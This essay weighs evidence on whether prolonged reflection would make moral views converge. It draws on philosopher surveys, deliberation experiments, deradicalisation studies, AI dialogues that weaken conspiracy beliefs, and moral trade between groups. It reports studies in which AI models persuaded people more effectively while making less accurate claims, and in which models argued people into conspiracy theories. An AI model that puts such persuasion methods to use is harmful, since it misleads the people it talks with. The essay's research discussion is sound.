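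Philosophers agree more about some practical questions than about the foundations of ethics. In a 2020 survey, 82% of the philosophers who answered thought abortion in the first three months permissible in ordinary circumstances, and 75% thought capital punishment impermissible. So people can disagree about the foundations and still reach the same verdict on a case, as Parfit hoped. But philosophers also tend to have similar political outlooks and educations, which could explain the agreement instead. They split almost evenly on whether it is permissible to eat meat, which most people in their societies do.

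The surveys are imperfect evidence about what reflection does. Three-quarters of the philosophers approached in 2020 did not complete the questionnaire, and those who did mostly belonged to one English-speaking tradition. Academic philosophers also build careers by criticizing one another's theories, so they may defend small differences that people in a calmer setting would drop. It can also be hard to tell whether studying a subject changed people's views or attracted people who already held them. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion, 78% of those who took a side believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers, but many of the specialists probably chose the subject because they were religious.

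Most of the net changes among people who answered both surveys were smaller than two percentage points. Individual changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out, but the organisers took the figures as some confirmation that philosophers seldom change their views. Where a department's views shifted more than those of its long-serving members, younger philosophers often accounted for much of the difference. This fits the earlier suggestion that some moral changes happen only with a new generation.

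When asked whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, about 70% of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that they can. If these philosophers are right, people could still disagree after centuries of reflection without anyone having reasoned badly.

### What the order of the questions did

Philosophers could disagree and still each hold a well-considered view. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested how stable philosophers' views are. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

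Each participant rated two versions of the trolley problem, a puzzle about killing one person to save five, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Everyone rated Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a side track where it will kill one person. The other version was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker in front of the boxcar, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into its path.

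The order made a considerable difference. People gave Switch an average rating of 3.2 (slightly good) when they saw it first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they had already judged one of the other cases. Only 24% thought Push and Switch equally bad (or good) if they saw Switch first, but 45% did if they saw Push first. Philosophers were about as susceptible as everyone else. Even among 99 professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated Switch and the other case the same in one order and 56% did in the reverse order.

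The researchers also described a disease that would kill 800 people and asked participants to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. The same outcomes can be described as 600 people dying for certain and a three-in-four chance that all 800 die. Across this case and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as people being saved, and 79% did when they were described as people dying.

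To get half the participants to reflect, the researchers made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering and asked them to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order and wording affected them just as much. On its own, this is weak evidence about a long reflection, since the typical participant in this group spent only about a minute and a half on the first trolley case. But 77% of the philosophers already knew the trolley problem and the principle it illustrates, and 40% said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that these philosophers were less susceptible to the effects of order and wording, although the smaller samples made a difference harder to detect.

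Other researchers have since confirmed that order affects moral philosophers' judgements, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. The 2020 survey of philosophers also found this effect. Among those who gave a definite answer, 89% would divert the trolley in one order and 78% in the other. However, the organisers found no significant effect of order in nine other pairs of related questions, such as whether God exists and why the laws of physics are suitable for life. Answers to the trolley problem may be unusually sensitive to order.

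Unstable judgements about cases do not always lead to unstable principles. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which philosophers saw the cases affected whether they went on to endorse the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect. In the later study it did not, with 59% endorsing the doctrine after one order and 62% after the other.

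These experiments are still some evidence for Gloor's suggestion that a person might end up with different values if she met the arguments in a different order. Reflective equilibrium starts from a person's considered judgements, and a philosopher who has thought about a case for years may still judge it differently depending on what she read a minute earlier. Over a longer period she could examine the cases in both orders, notice the discrepancy and decide what to do about it. In the disease and nuclear cases, people's choices were less lopsided once they had also seen a case with the opposite wording. They may have noticed that the wording was influencing them, or only wanted to be consistent with their previous answer, which was itself biased.

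### Mediators and persuaders

The kind of deliberation that worked in Dallas is expensive, and few people can take part. Fishkin and his co-authors suggest holding many more discussions by video, with an automated moderator. AI could also help write down what a group has agreed on.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) with a system called the "Habermas Machine". Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a social or political question, and a language model turned these opinions into a statement that it predicted the whole group would endorse. The members then criticised the draft, and the model revised it. In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and members of a group often held more similar views afterwards. The researchers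 repeated the result with a representative sample of the British public.

The language model in that study is now several generations old, so a current system could probably write better statements. But the main limitation is that the researchers trained the system to find words people would endorse, and better statements would not change that. A group divided over the newborn bonds might all accept that "the government should help children get a good start in life where it can afford to", and still disagree about the bonds. The most successful statements made room for objections while respecting the majority's position. This is a useful way to reach a settlement, but Ord wants more than that from a long reflection, and a majority can be wrong.

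AI can also change minds much more directly. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with nearly 77,000 people about 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of the models' claims. Special training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and certain instructions up to 27%. The most effective approach was to give people a great deal of information. But where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also tended to make their claims less accurate.

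Hackenburg and colleagues later compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026. AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An argument from a current AI system may therefore be among the most convincing that most people have heard.

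A speaker's skill at persuasion does not make a claim more likely to be true. Suppose a speaker convinces 60% of listeners when a claim is true and 30% when it is false. A listener who was undecided and is then convinced should think the claim about 67% likely (0.60/0.90). If a much better speaker convinces 95% of listeners of true claims and 90% of false ones, the same listener should think the claim only about 51% likely (0.95/1.85), because the speaker would almost certainly have convinced her either way. As persuaders improve, being convinced by them is weaker evidence that a claim is true, unless they improve mainly at arguing for true claims.

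AI persuasion can lead people towards the truth, as when a conversation with an AI system weakens someone's belief in a conspiracy theory. Researchers can check factual claims against the record, as Hackenburg and his co-authors did with political ones. They cannot check in this way whether honour is worth dying for, or whether a galaxy of blissful minds is better than a few worlds of artists. If everyone in a long reflection took advice from the same persuasive system, they might all come to agree on such questions, but their agreement would be very weak evidence that they were right.

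One precaution would be to have equally capable systems argue opposite sides to separate groups of people, and to give little weight to a conclusion if its opposite proved just as convincing. The mock juries show why even this could mislead, since one side may have the more stirring arguments in every group. It would still be much safer than letting people hear only one adviser, particularly if the adviser's owner had already decided what people should think.

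### From a weekend to several centuries

The Dallas figures are compatible with very different long-run outcomes. If every further weekend removed the same share of the remaining disagreement as the first, ten weekends in total would reduce the average gap between the parties from 3.9 points to about 0.3. But the first weekend may have removed most of the misunderstandings, leaving a gap of 3.0 points that would never close because it reflects different values. An experiment with one round of deliberation cannot distinguish these possibilities. The fading of some effects over the following year does not settle the question either, because participants had returned to ordinary conditions after three days in unusually good ones, and people in a long reflection might never have to return.

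The evidence from philosophers covers a longer period, but their conditions were not ideal either. Eleven years is short, and they spent it competing for jobs and attention. Someone with Parfit's early optimism could add that secular ethics is still young, and that physicists also disagreed for a long time before they had good methods. But moral philosophers have had more time, training and exposure to opposing arguments than almost anyone, and a long reflection is supposed to provide all three. If these advantages produced strong convergence, we would expect at least a small sign of it between 2009 and 2020.

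The experiments also covered different topics from those a long reflection would consider. Americans already had party loyalties about refugees and health care, which deliberation could weaken. Hardly anybody has a party loyalty about population ethics or the welfare of digital minds, so the 21 less polarised proposals in Dallas may be the better guide. On most of those, the parties did not move significantly closer. Loyalties could still form later, once groups had money or territory at stake in the answers.

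A more informative experiment would separate several mixed communities for years instead of days, give them the same evidence, and ask them about values as well as policies. If the communities converged without contact, fashion and group pressure would be less plausible explanations than they are when people in a single room agree. If each community came to agree on a different view, that would be a small-scale example of the divergence that the Colorado groups and the mock juries suggest could happen over centuries.

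## What has made committed believers change their minds

Fanatics are much harder to study than the voters in Dallas or professional philosophers, because they seldom volunteer for experiments. Researchers have usually reached them, or people somewhat like them, during a conflict or after a defeat. When such people changed their minds, several things had usually happened to them at once, and argument was often the least important of them.

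### Money and sacred land

In 2005, shortly before Israel withdrew from Gaza, the psychologist Jeremy Ginges, the anthropologist Scott Atran and their co-authors asked 601 Jewish settlers to react to a hypothetical peace deal. They published the results in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), along with those of similar experiments on 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom supported Hamas or Islamic Jihad.

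Each participant considered one of three versions of a deal. In the settlers' basic version, Israel would give up nearly all of the West Bank and Gaza in return for peace. The second added a material benefit, such as a large sum of money. The third added no material benefit, but Palestinians would also give up something sacred to them, the right of refugees to return to their former homes in Israel. Palestinian participants considered deals with the same structure, in which they would give up the right of return or sovereignty over Jerusalem.

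Adding money made the deal more attractive to participants who valued the land without treating it as sacred, as an economist would expect. But nearly half of the settlers said that Jews must never give up any part of the land, however great the benefit. Among these settlers, the money increased anger and support for violent opposition, while a painful concession by the other side reduced both. Palestinians who refused on principle to compromise showed the same pattern.

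Atran later got similar answers in person. He asked Mousa Abu Marzook, a Hamas leader, whether Palestinians might give up the right of return in exchange for substantial American aid, and Marzook answered that they did not sell themselves. When Atran suggested an Israeli apology instead, Marzook said it would be important as a beginning, but not enough.

A later article that draws on this research, *What Sustains Wars*, warns that programmes that mainly try to buy off committed extremists could well backfire. But money and practical benefits do not offend everyone. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* found that representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians both preferred 55 of 256 possible deals to the status quo. The most popular deals improved daily life, for example through freedom of movement and the release of prisoners. Such samples include many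 people who hold nothing about the conflict sacred, and freedom of movement may not feel like a bribe the way cash does.

The participants in the 2007 experiments became less hostile to a compromise because their enemies would also lose something sacred. Nobody tried to persuade them that the land was not sacred, and there is no sign that any of them came to think so. This finding matters for a long reflection, which its proponents imagine taking place amid great wealth. A rich society might be wrong to assume that it could satisfy everyone with enough resources, since a man who would be insulted by an offer of a billion dollars for a holy city might be just as insulted by an offer of a thousand galaxies.

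### Germans after 1945

Nazi Germany is the best-known case of a fanatical society that changed. Its people suffered total defeat, lived under foreign occupation, saw evidence of the regime's crimes and spent the following decades in countries that condemned it. If all this could not change people who had learned to hate Jews as children, centuries of discussion might not change them either.

In *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth looked for lasting effects of Nazi schooling in surveys from 1996 and 2006, in which about 5,300 Germans answered questions about Jews. They classed anyone who gave extreme answers to several questions as a committed antisemite. Such people were two to three times as common among Germans who had grown up under the Nazis as in the population as a whole.

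Germans who were older still, and had left school before Hitler took power, were less antisemitic, so old age does not explain this. The difference was largest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914, so schooling seems to have had the most effect where it reinforced what children heard at home. Someone born in 1930 was 15 when the war ended and 76 at the time of the second survey, so for some people the effects of twelve years of indoctrination persisted through six decades of evidence against it.

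But committed antisemites were a small minority in every age group, including this one. Nobody asked German schoolchildren the same questions in 1944, so we can't tell how many of them were committed antisemites who later changed their minds. The study shows that some people kept what they had learned, but most may have given it up.

Opinion polls from the post-war years suggest that many adults did change their minds, though not at first. In polls that the American occupation authorities took between November 1945 and December 1946, an average of 47% of Germans in their zone thought National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out. By August 1947 the figure was 55%, even though the Allies had by then held the main Nuremberg trial, shown Germans films of the concentration camps and removed many Nazis from their jobs.

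In 1952, 37% of West Germans told the Allensbach polling institute that it would be better for Germany to have no Jews in the country. By 1963 the figure was 18%. Over those eleven years, perhaps a fifth of the adult population had died and been replaced by younger people. Even if none of the new adults agreed with the statement, this would have lowered the figure only to about 30%, assuming that those who died had held average views. More than half of the fall therefore probably came from people changing their answer.

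Some West Germans who stopped expressing support for Nazism after the war may only have learned what not to tell pollsters. Others may have sincerely changed their minds because they were doing well under the new system. In 1951, 42% of West Germans said that the country had been best off between 1933 and the war, and only 2% chose the present. After a decade of rapid growth, most chose the present. If prosperity explains much of the change, people came to reject Nazism partly because democracy had made them richer, which is not a moral reason. A long reflection could probably offer prosperity too, but prosperity might also have reconciled Germans to a dictatorship that had won the war and governed competently.

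### Detained Tamil Tigers

Deradicalisation programmes deliberately try to change the minds of people in custody, as happened to many Germans by accident. Psychologists have tried to measure the effects of only a few, including one in Sri Lanka. The Tamil Tigers fought there from 1983 for an independent Tamil state and often used suicide bombers. The army destroyed the organisation in 2009, and the government sent roughly 12,000 of its former members to rehabilitation centres.

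The programme suited Kruglanski, Bélanger and colleagues' (2013) theory that people join violent causes partly because they want to matter. This desire can be strong enough to make them sacrifice their lives. If the theory is right, a fighter who can gain respect in another way, for instance by learning a trade and supporting his family, is more likely to give up his cause. This resembles Katsafanas's suggestion that people often want something to devote themselves to before they have found a cause.

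For *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (2017), Webber, Chernikova and colleagues followed detainees for a year. Some received a full programme that included education, job training and counselling, while others received only a minimal version. Those who had lasting opportunities to earn a sense of personal importance became significantly less extreme. In a second study, former fighters who had completed the programme and gone home expressed less extreme views than other Tamils in their communities.

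The comparison within the detention centres is useful because all the detainees had lost the war and could no longer take orders from the Tigers, whose leaders were dead. Defeat and separation from the group should therefore have affected everyone similarly, and any remaining difference might be due to the programme. But the researchers did not assign detainees to the two versions at random. If the authorities gave the full programme to those who already seemed more cooperative, those detainees might have moderated faster anyway.

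The answers are also hard to interpret. Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work* says the detainees "reported" lower extremism, but they did so while in the custody of the government they had fought. A detainee who wanted to go home had a good reason to sound moderate, whatever he believed. *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka’s Post-war ‘Rehabilitation’ Program*, an article on the website of the Tamil association Ilankai Tamil Sangam, says that people suffered horrors in the programme and that it reinforced many of the grievances behind the war. The association is not neutral, but if the article is even partly right, some of the detainees probably answered out of fear.

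Fear might also explain why the former fighters in the second study expressed milder views than their civilian neighbours. They presumably started out with more extreme views, so either the programme worked very well or they were more careful about what they said. Suppose 40% of both groups privately still supported armed struggle. If three-quarters of the supporters among the former fighters hid their views, but only a quarter of those among the civilians did, the researchers would find support of 10% among the former fighters and 30% among the civilians.

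Researchers who study terrorism distinguish disengagement, which means giving up violence, from deradicalisation, which means giving up the beliefs behind it. The Sri Lankan evidence is stronger for disengagement, since the Tigers have not resumed the war. It is only weak evidence about whether argument changes fanatics, because the programme did not depend on refuting their beliefs. Peaceful people disagree about whether Tamils should have their own state, and a former fighter could learn carpentry, return to his family and still think that they should.

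### What AI dialogues did to conspiracy beliefs

The clearest evidence on whether argument changes minds comes from people who had not lost a war or left a group. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether better evidence would persuade people who believe conspiracy theories. Until recently, many psychologists thought evidence would hardly affect these people because their beliefs satisfy a need, such as a wish for certainty or control.

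Researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the theory was to be true, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model the researchers had instructed to talk them out of it. The model responded to the evidence each person had given, in three exchanges that took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

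Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in another. The change had not faded after two months. Belief also fell among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, but the effect was only 5.8 points, with a margin of error nearly as large.

In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about problems with the data behind these figures. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that Costello, Pennycook and Rand had inconsistently applied their rules for including participants, and that a programming error had added extra rows to the data. In September 2026 they released a corrected archive, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and still put the average reduction at about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots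 help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), a follow-up by the same authors, investigated why the dialogues work by changing one aspect of the conversation at a time. The table gives the average fall in belief for the main versions in the first experiment, which had 1,290 participants.

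| Version of the dialogue | Average fall (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Usual dialogue | 10.9 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| The exchange is presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI informs people without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| The AI gives answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| The AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly worse than the usual one, though the samples were too small to detect differences under about 6 points. In a second experiment, one tailored message had most of the effect of a whole conversation. Another study, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues still work when people think they are talking to a human. So facts and reasons seem to have caused most of the change.

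The effect also appeared in people one might expect to resist. In the second experiment, belief fell by 7.3 points relative to the control group even among the quarter of participants who said most strongly that their friends and relatives believed the theory. In a reanalysis of the 2024 data, the treatment lowered belief by about 12 points even among people who scored well below average on a measure of open-minded thinking, which included the statement that what you believe is more important than the evidence against it.

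This supports the hope that reflection would undermine creeds with false premises. Antisemitic conspiracy theories are an important example. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tried the method on 1,224 people who believed one. Their belief weakened, and those who had begun with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably. At least some of their hostility seems to have depended on the false belief, unlike that of the man who goes on hating his neighbours after learning that they are innocent.

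But most participants in these studies did not stop believing. In the first experiment of the 2026 follow-up, the usual dialogue lowered average belief from about 80 to about 70, and only one in six of those who had thought their theory probably true came to think it probably false. The participants were also ordinary Americans who had agreed to take a paid survey. Most could give up a theory about the moon landing or President Kennedy without losing their friends, their job or their place in heaven, while someone who has killed for a theory has far more to lose by doubting it.

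It is also unclear whether the dialogues with AI make people less willing to use violence. Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran them within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025 (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 2026). Belief in conspiracy theories about these events fell by about 7 points, even though the AI had few facts to work with. In the Kirk experiment, the dialogue had no effect on support for political violence. Average support was already only about 12 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it had little room to fall, and an experiment with people who strongly support violence might turn out differently.

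The method can also spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a language model argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, arguing for the theory raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0.

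The last result suggests that argument favours the truth if the people or machines arguing are honest. Rules against lying would therefore help a long reflection a good deal, at least on questions of fact.

### When prophecies fail

A prophecy with a date should be easier to refute than a conspiracy theory, whose believers can always say that the plotters hid the evidence. But the most famous study of a failed prophecy, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), suggested that refutation could make believers more fervent. In it, the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who had predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither came, the group announced that its faith had saved the world and began looking for converts.

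Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. Some members had left jobs for the prophecy and could not easily admit they had been wrong, but they could reduce their discomfort by persuading others that they had been right. If most believers behave this way, exposing a fanatical creed as false could help spread it.

The story may not be true. Festinger's papers became available to researchers in early 2025, and Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, concludes that Martin took back her prediction, the group broke up and its members stopped trying to convert people, which is nearly the opposite of the story. Kelly also found that the researchers, who had joined the group under false pretences, influenced what they were supposed to be observing. According to an article on the history site Bunk, one of them, Henry Riecken, quickly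 gained high status among the believers, who called him "Brother Henry".

In a comment on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion of Kelly's work, one reader jokes that Festinger's team, as Kelly describes it, fits its own theory of how believers respond to failed prophecy. The team made a bold prediction about how believers would behave, saw it fail, and then campaigned successfully to spread it. Trained investigators with a public reputation may therefore respond to bad evidence much as cultists are supposed to.

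Even on Kelly's account, Martin's group is weak evidence that refutation works on fanatics. It was tiny and only a few months old, and its members could return to ordinary lives. They also faced ridicule in the newspapers and trouble with the police, so the failed prediction may not have been the only reason the group broke up. Charles Freeman, who had killed his daughter, kept his faith when she did not rise from the dead, and he had far more reason than Martin's followers to avoid admitting a mistake.

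The case does remove one reason for pessimism. Anyone who believed, because of Festinger's book, that public refutation usually strengthens a creed should now be much less confident of it. The earlier suggestion of keeping public records of what each creed predicts therefore looks somewhat more promising, since some believers may pay attention when a prediction fails.

### What a peaceful reflection could supply

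A long reflection would provide plenty of argument. The AI dialogues suggest that this would do more good than many psychologists once expected, provided that believers listen and the dispute is about facts. If an eight-minute conversation can move a confident believer by ten points, a patient adviser available for years might achieve much more, though nobody has yet tested this on people committed to violence.

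In Ord's plan for a long reflection, humanity reflects after it has become secure, and nobody conquers anyone else to improve their values. The absence of defeat may matter less than it seems, since polls in occupied Germany found little early sign that defeat by itself had changed people's opinions of Nazism. But defeat did remove the Nazis from power, stop them from teaching children and make it safe to disagree with them. A fanatical community that entered a long reflection undefeated would keep its schools and its police, and members who began to doubt would still have to hide it.

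Someone would then have to decide whether to separate people from such a community. The Sri Lankan government could do this because it had won a war and held its enemies in camps. The organisers of a long reflection could hardly do the same without becoming the kind of authority that critics like Hanson fear, and they would learn little from people who were afraid of them. They could more easily guarantee a safe place to go for anyone who wanted to leave, but this would help only people who already had doubts.

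New status is easier to provide. A wealthy society could offer people many ways to earn respect other than fighting for a cause, and if Kruglanski and his co-authors are right, this would weaken the appeal of violent movements even if nobody refuted their doctrines. But if machines did nearly all the useful work in such a society, a job would no longer make a former fighter feel needed, and a sacred struggle might be one of the few things left that seemed to require him.

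A man who leaves a movement for a better life elsewhere may not have discovered that its values were wrong, and he might return to them if his new life went badly. If the goal is only to keep fanatics from controlling the future, his leaving may be enough as long as the new life lasts.

### Very long lives

If people kept living and having children as they do now, MacAskill's 10,000 years would span hundreds of generations. But a society with the technology he imagines could probably slow or stop ageing, so the same people might be alive at the beginning and the end. Any moral change that depends on the old dying and the young thinking differently would then slow greatly or stop.

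How much this matters depends on how many people can never change their minds. Suppose that 20% of humanity holds some cruel view, and that a tenth of these people will never give it up, while the rest each have a 1% chance of doing so every year. If nobody dies and nobody new adopts the view, about 9% of humanity will still hold it after 100 years and just over 2% after 500 years. By then, nearly all of those left will be the people who can never change their minds, who would number 200 million in a world of 10 billion. If people had ordinary lifespans and children did not adopt their parents' view, it would disappear in about a century.

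Long lives might also make people less willing to change. Someone who had served a cause for 600 years would have more friends in it, more sacrifices to justify and probably more wealth and influence than a recent recruit. Martin's followers seem to have recovered from their mistake quickly, perhaps because they had been involved for only months. But someone who had served for centuries would also have had many more chances to meet the cause's opponents, watch its predictions fail and start again somewhere else.

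We know too little about why attitudes harden to say which effect would be larger. The Germans in the 2015 study had kept what they learned at school into their sixties and seventies. A treatment that restored youth might restore some openness to new ideas if people lose it because their brains age, but it would not if they lose it because they have built a family and a reputation around their views. All present evidence on this is about people with less than a hundred years in which to change.

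The death of older generations has not always improved moral views either. Schools in Nazi Germany produced young people who were more antisemitic than their elders, and if the regime had survived, opposition would have shrunk as each older generation died. If people had lived much longer, there would still have been Germans who grew up before Hitler and remembered having Jewish neighbours and classmates. In a long reflection with ordinary lifespans, the moral views that survived would depend heavily on who taught the children. People who lived for thousands of years could preserve good views, as well as bad ones, when younger generations rejected them.

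## Compromise and the terms of taking part

A long reflection could end well even if people never agreed, because people with different values can bargain. MacAskill described an early version of such a bargain, in which one part of civilisation pursues art while another pursues pure bliss. Each side might get nearly everything it wanted without changing its mind. But some values are much easier to reconcile than others, and a few people who reject compromise could spoil a bargain for everyone else.

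### How moral trade works

In *Moral Trade* (2015), Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. His main example is a deal between two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because farmed animals suffer, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to such charities but thinks that animals don't matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Paul thinks the extra several hundred dollars a year is well worth a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles what she does for animals at a modest cost. Both think the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's moral views.

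People who directly oppose each other can trade too. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so both would do better to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The deal can still benefit both if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own campaign uses money twice as well as the other's, each would value the two political donations together as much as $500 for their own side. Both should still accept if they think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

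Ord stresses the default, meaning what would happen without a deal. People will freely accept a deal only if they think it is at least as good as the default, so someone who would do well without a deal can hold out for more.

Victoria also has to trust that Paul isn't eating bacon when she is away, and that he would not have given up meat anyway. Inspections and contracts help with the first problem, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to make contracts that nobody could break. But no contract can show what Paul would have done without it. Similarly, a group with no use for a distant galaxy could pretend to want it so that others would offer something in exchange for its claim.

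### Dividing the galaxies

In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse apply moral trade to the whole future. They imagine that most people have common-sense values, which a rich and happy civilisation in one galaxy would satisfy almost completely. A minority are total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. Under the trade, the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy within reach.

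Suppose, for example, that a billion galaxies are within reach and the majority has 90% of the power. Without a deal, the two groups would divide every galaxy, including ours, in proportion to their power. Suppose also that the majority cares only about how much of the Milky Way it has, while the minority values all galaxies equally. The table gives each group's share of its best possible future, judged by its own values.

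| Arrangement | Common-sense majority | Utilitarian minority |
|---|---|---|
| No deal: 90% and 10% of every galaxy | 90% | 10% |
| Deal: the Milky Way for the majority, the rest for the minority | 100% | 99.9999999% |

The majority gives up its claim to about 900 million galaxies' worth of resources it has no use for, while the minority gives up a tenth of one galaxy.

The result depends on what would happen without a deal. If the majority could take everything anyway, the minority would have to offer it something else. The minority might not have to offer much if the majority didn't care what happened elsewhere, since the majority would then lose nothing it valued. But if most people thought a galaxy of blissful computer-based minds was an abomination, they would object strongly to the deal and might refuse it.

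Groups could also trade because they care about different times and places. One might be especially attached to our solar system, while another would be just as happy far away. One might want benefits for people alive now, while another is willing to wait. Some might even accept a distant galaxy, at the risk that aliens have already settled it.

### Values that compete for the same resources

MacAskill and Moorhouse call two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, a group that cares only about bliss and a group that cares mainly about wisdom might create a society whose members are both blissful and very wise.

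A deal is harder if each group wants as much as possible of one specific thing. The two utilitarians described earlier disagree about whether serenity or exhilaration is the best experience, and each thinks the other's favourite is worth a tenth as much as their own. If they divide the galaxies equally, each gets 55% of what they want, and any other division would help one only by hurting the other. Both could do better with a third experience that they both rated highly. If each thought a blend of the two was 80% as good as their favourite, they could fill every galaxy with it and both get 80%. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that many such blends will exist for very specific values.

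People with similar views can be worse trading partners than people with different ones. In the Forethought essay, Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but of different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob cannot worship both gods in one act. Annie and Claudia could more easily agree to have some temples and some protected forests.

These conflicts may become more common, because reflection and wealth could lead more people to want some good without limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic in the relevant way, about one in 100 of those with unlimited wants would be. If everyone has equal power and people with limited wants trade away their entire share of the distant galaxies, the altruists would control about 1% of those galaxies instead of 0.1%, and people with other unlimited wants would control the rest.

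MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value if humanity survives rose from under 1% to 5–10% of what it could be. The rise reflects the promise of trade, but trade has limits, and even at the top of his range MacAskill expects nine-tenths of the possible value to be lost. Expected value is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. A figure of 7% could mean a 7% chance of the best future and otherwise nothing of value, or the certainty of a future 7% as good as the best. The estimate is a judgement, and someone who accepted the same arguments could reasonably choose a different number. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if great futures are a narrow target, partial convergence combined with trade is the most likely way to reach one.

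A footnote in the Forethought essay suggests that people might reach a bargain more easily before they reflect, because they do not yet know what they will come to value. Someone who might end up in a minority has a reason to protect minorities. But an early bargain would be a binding choice, and a long reflection is meant to postpone such choices until people understand them better. One solution would be to divide resources early and let each group decide later what to do with its share, though this would still bind people to a division before they had reflected on what a fair one was.

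### Threats

Moral trade can reward bad behaviour. Ord gives the example of a man who thinks animals have no moral value and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord thinks this is unlikely to make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop offering to pay if they believed their offers made things worse.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more worried about deliberate threats. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, she may hurt the animals, and if he agrees, she spends the resources on things he thinks worthless. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

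Carrying out even a few threats could do enormous harm. Another footnote in the Forethought essay gives an example in which people use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats. If good and bad things count equally, the future keeps 99 − 1 = 98% of its potential value. If bad things count 100 times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe.

Threats could be especially damaging for people who think good things can add only a limited amount of value. Suppose everything good in the universe is worth at most 100 points, while each world full of torture subtracts one point, without limit. A hundred and one such worlds would then outweigh everything good, and adding more happy galaxies could not make up for them. Some people with limited wants may therefore have the most to lose from threats, even though people with limited wants are the easiest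 to satisfy by trade.

Most legal systems forbid blackmail and extortion, but MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect it would be very hard to define all the threats that matter. If Alice owns a farm, she can say she was going to expand it anyway and is only offering to sell. Whether this is a threat depends on what she would have done if Bob did not exist, and the same problem makes it hard for Victoria to trust Paul. A firm policy of never paying might deter Alice if she only wanted money, but it would not deter someone who wanted to carry out the threat anyway.

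### People who will not bargain

Some people have values that no compromise could satisfy. A sect that wants there to be no unbelievers anywhere would not be satisfied with 99% of the galaxies if unbelievers lived in the remaining 1%. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and his co-authors call such preferences "fussy", because a fanatic may think that almost every possible arrangement of matter is immoral, including many that contain vast flourishing. Althaus has also commented that in a future of abundance, people may argue less about jobs and prices and more about ultimate values, on which fanatics might refuse to compromise.

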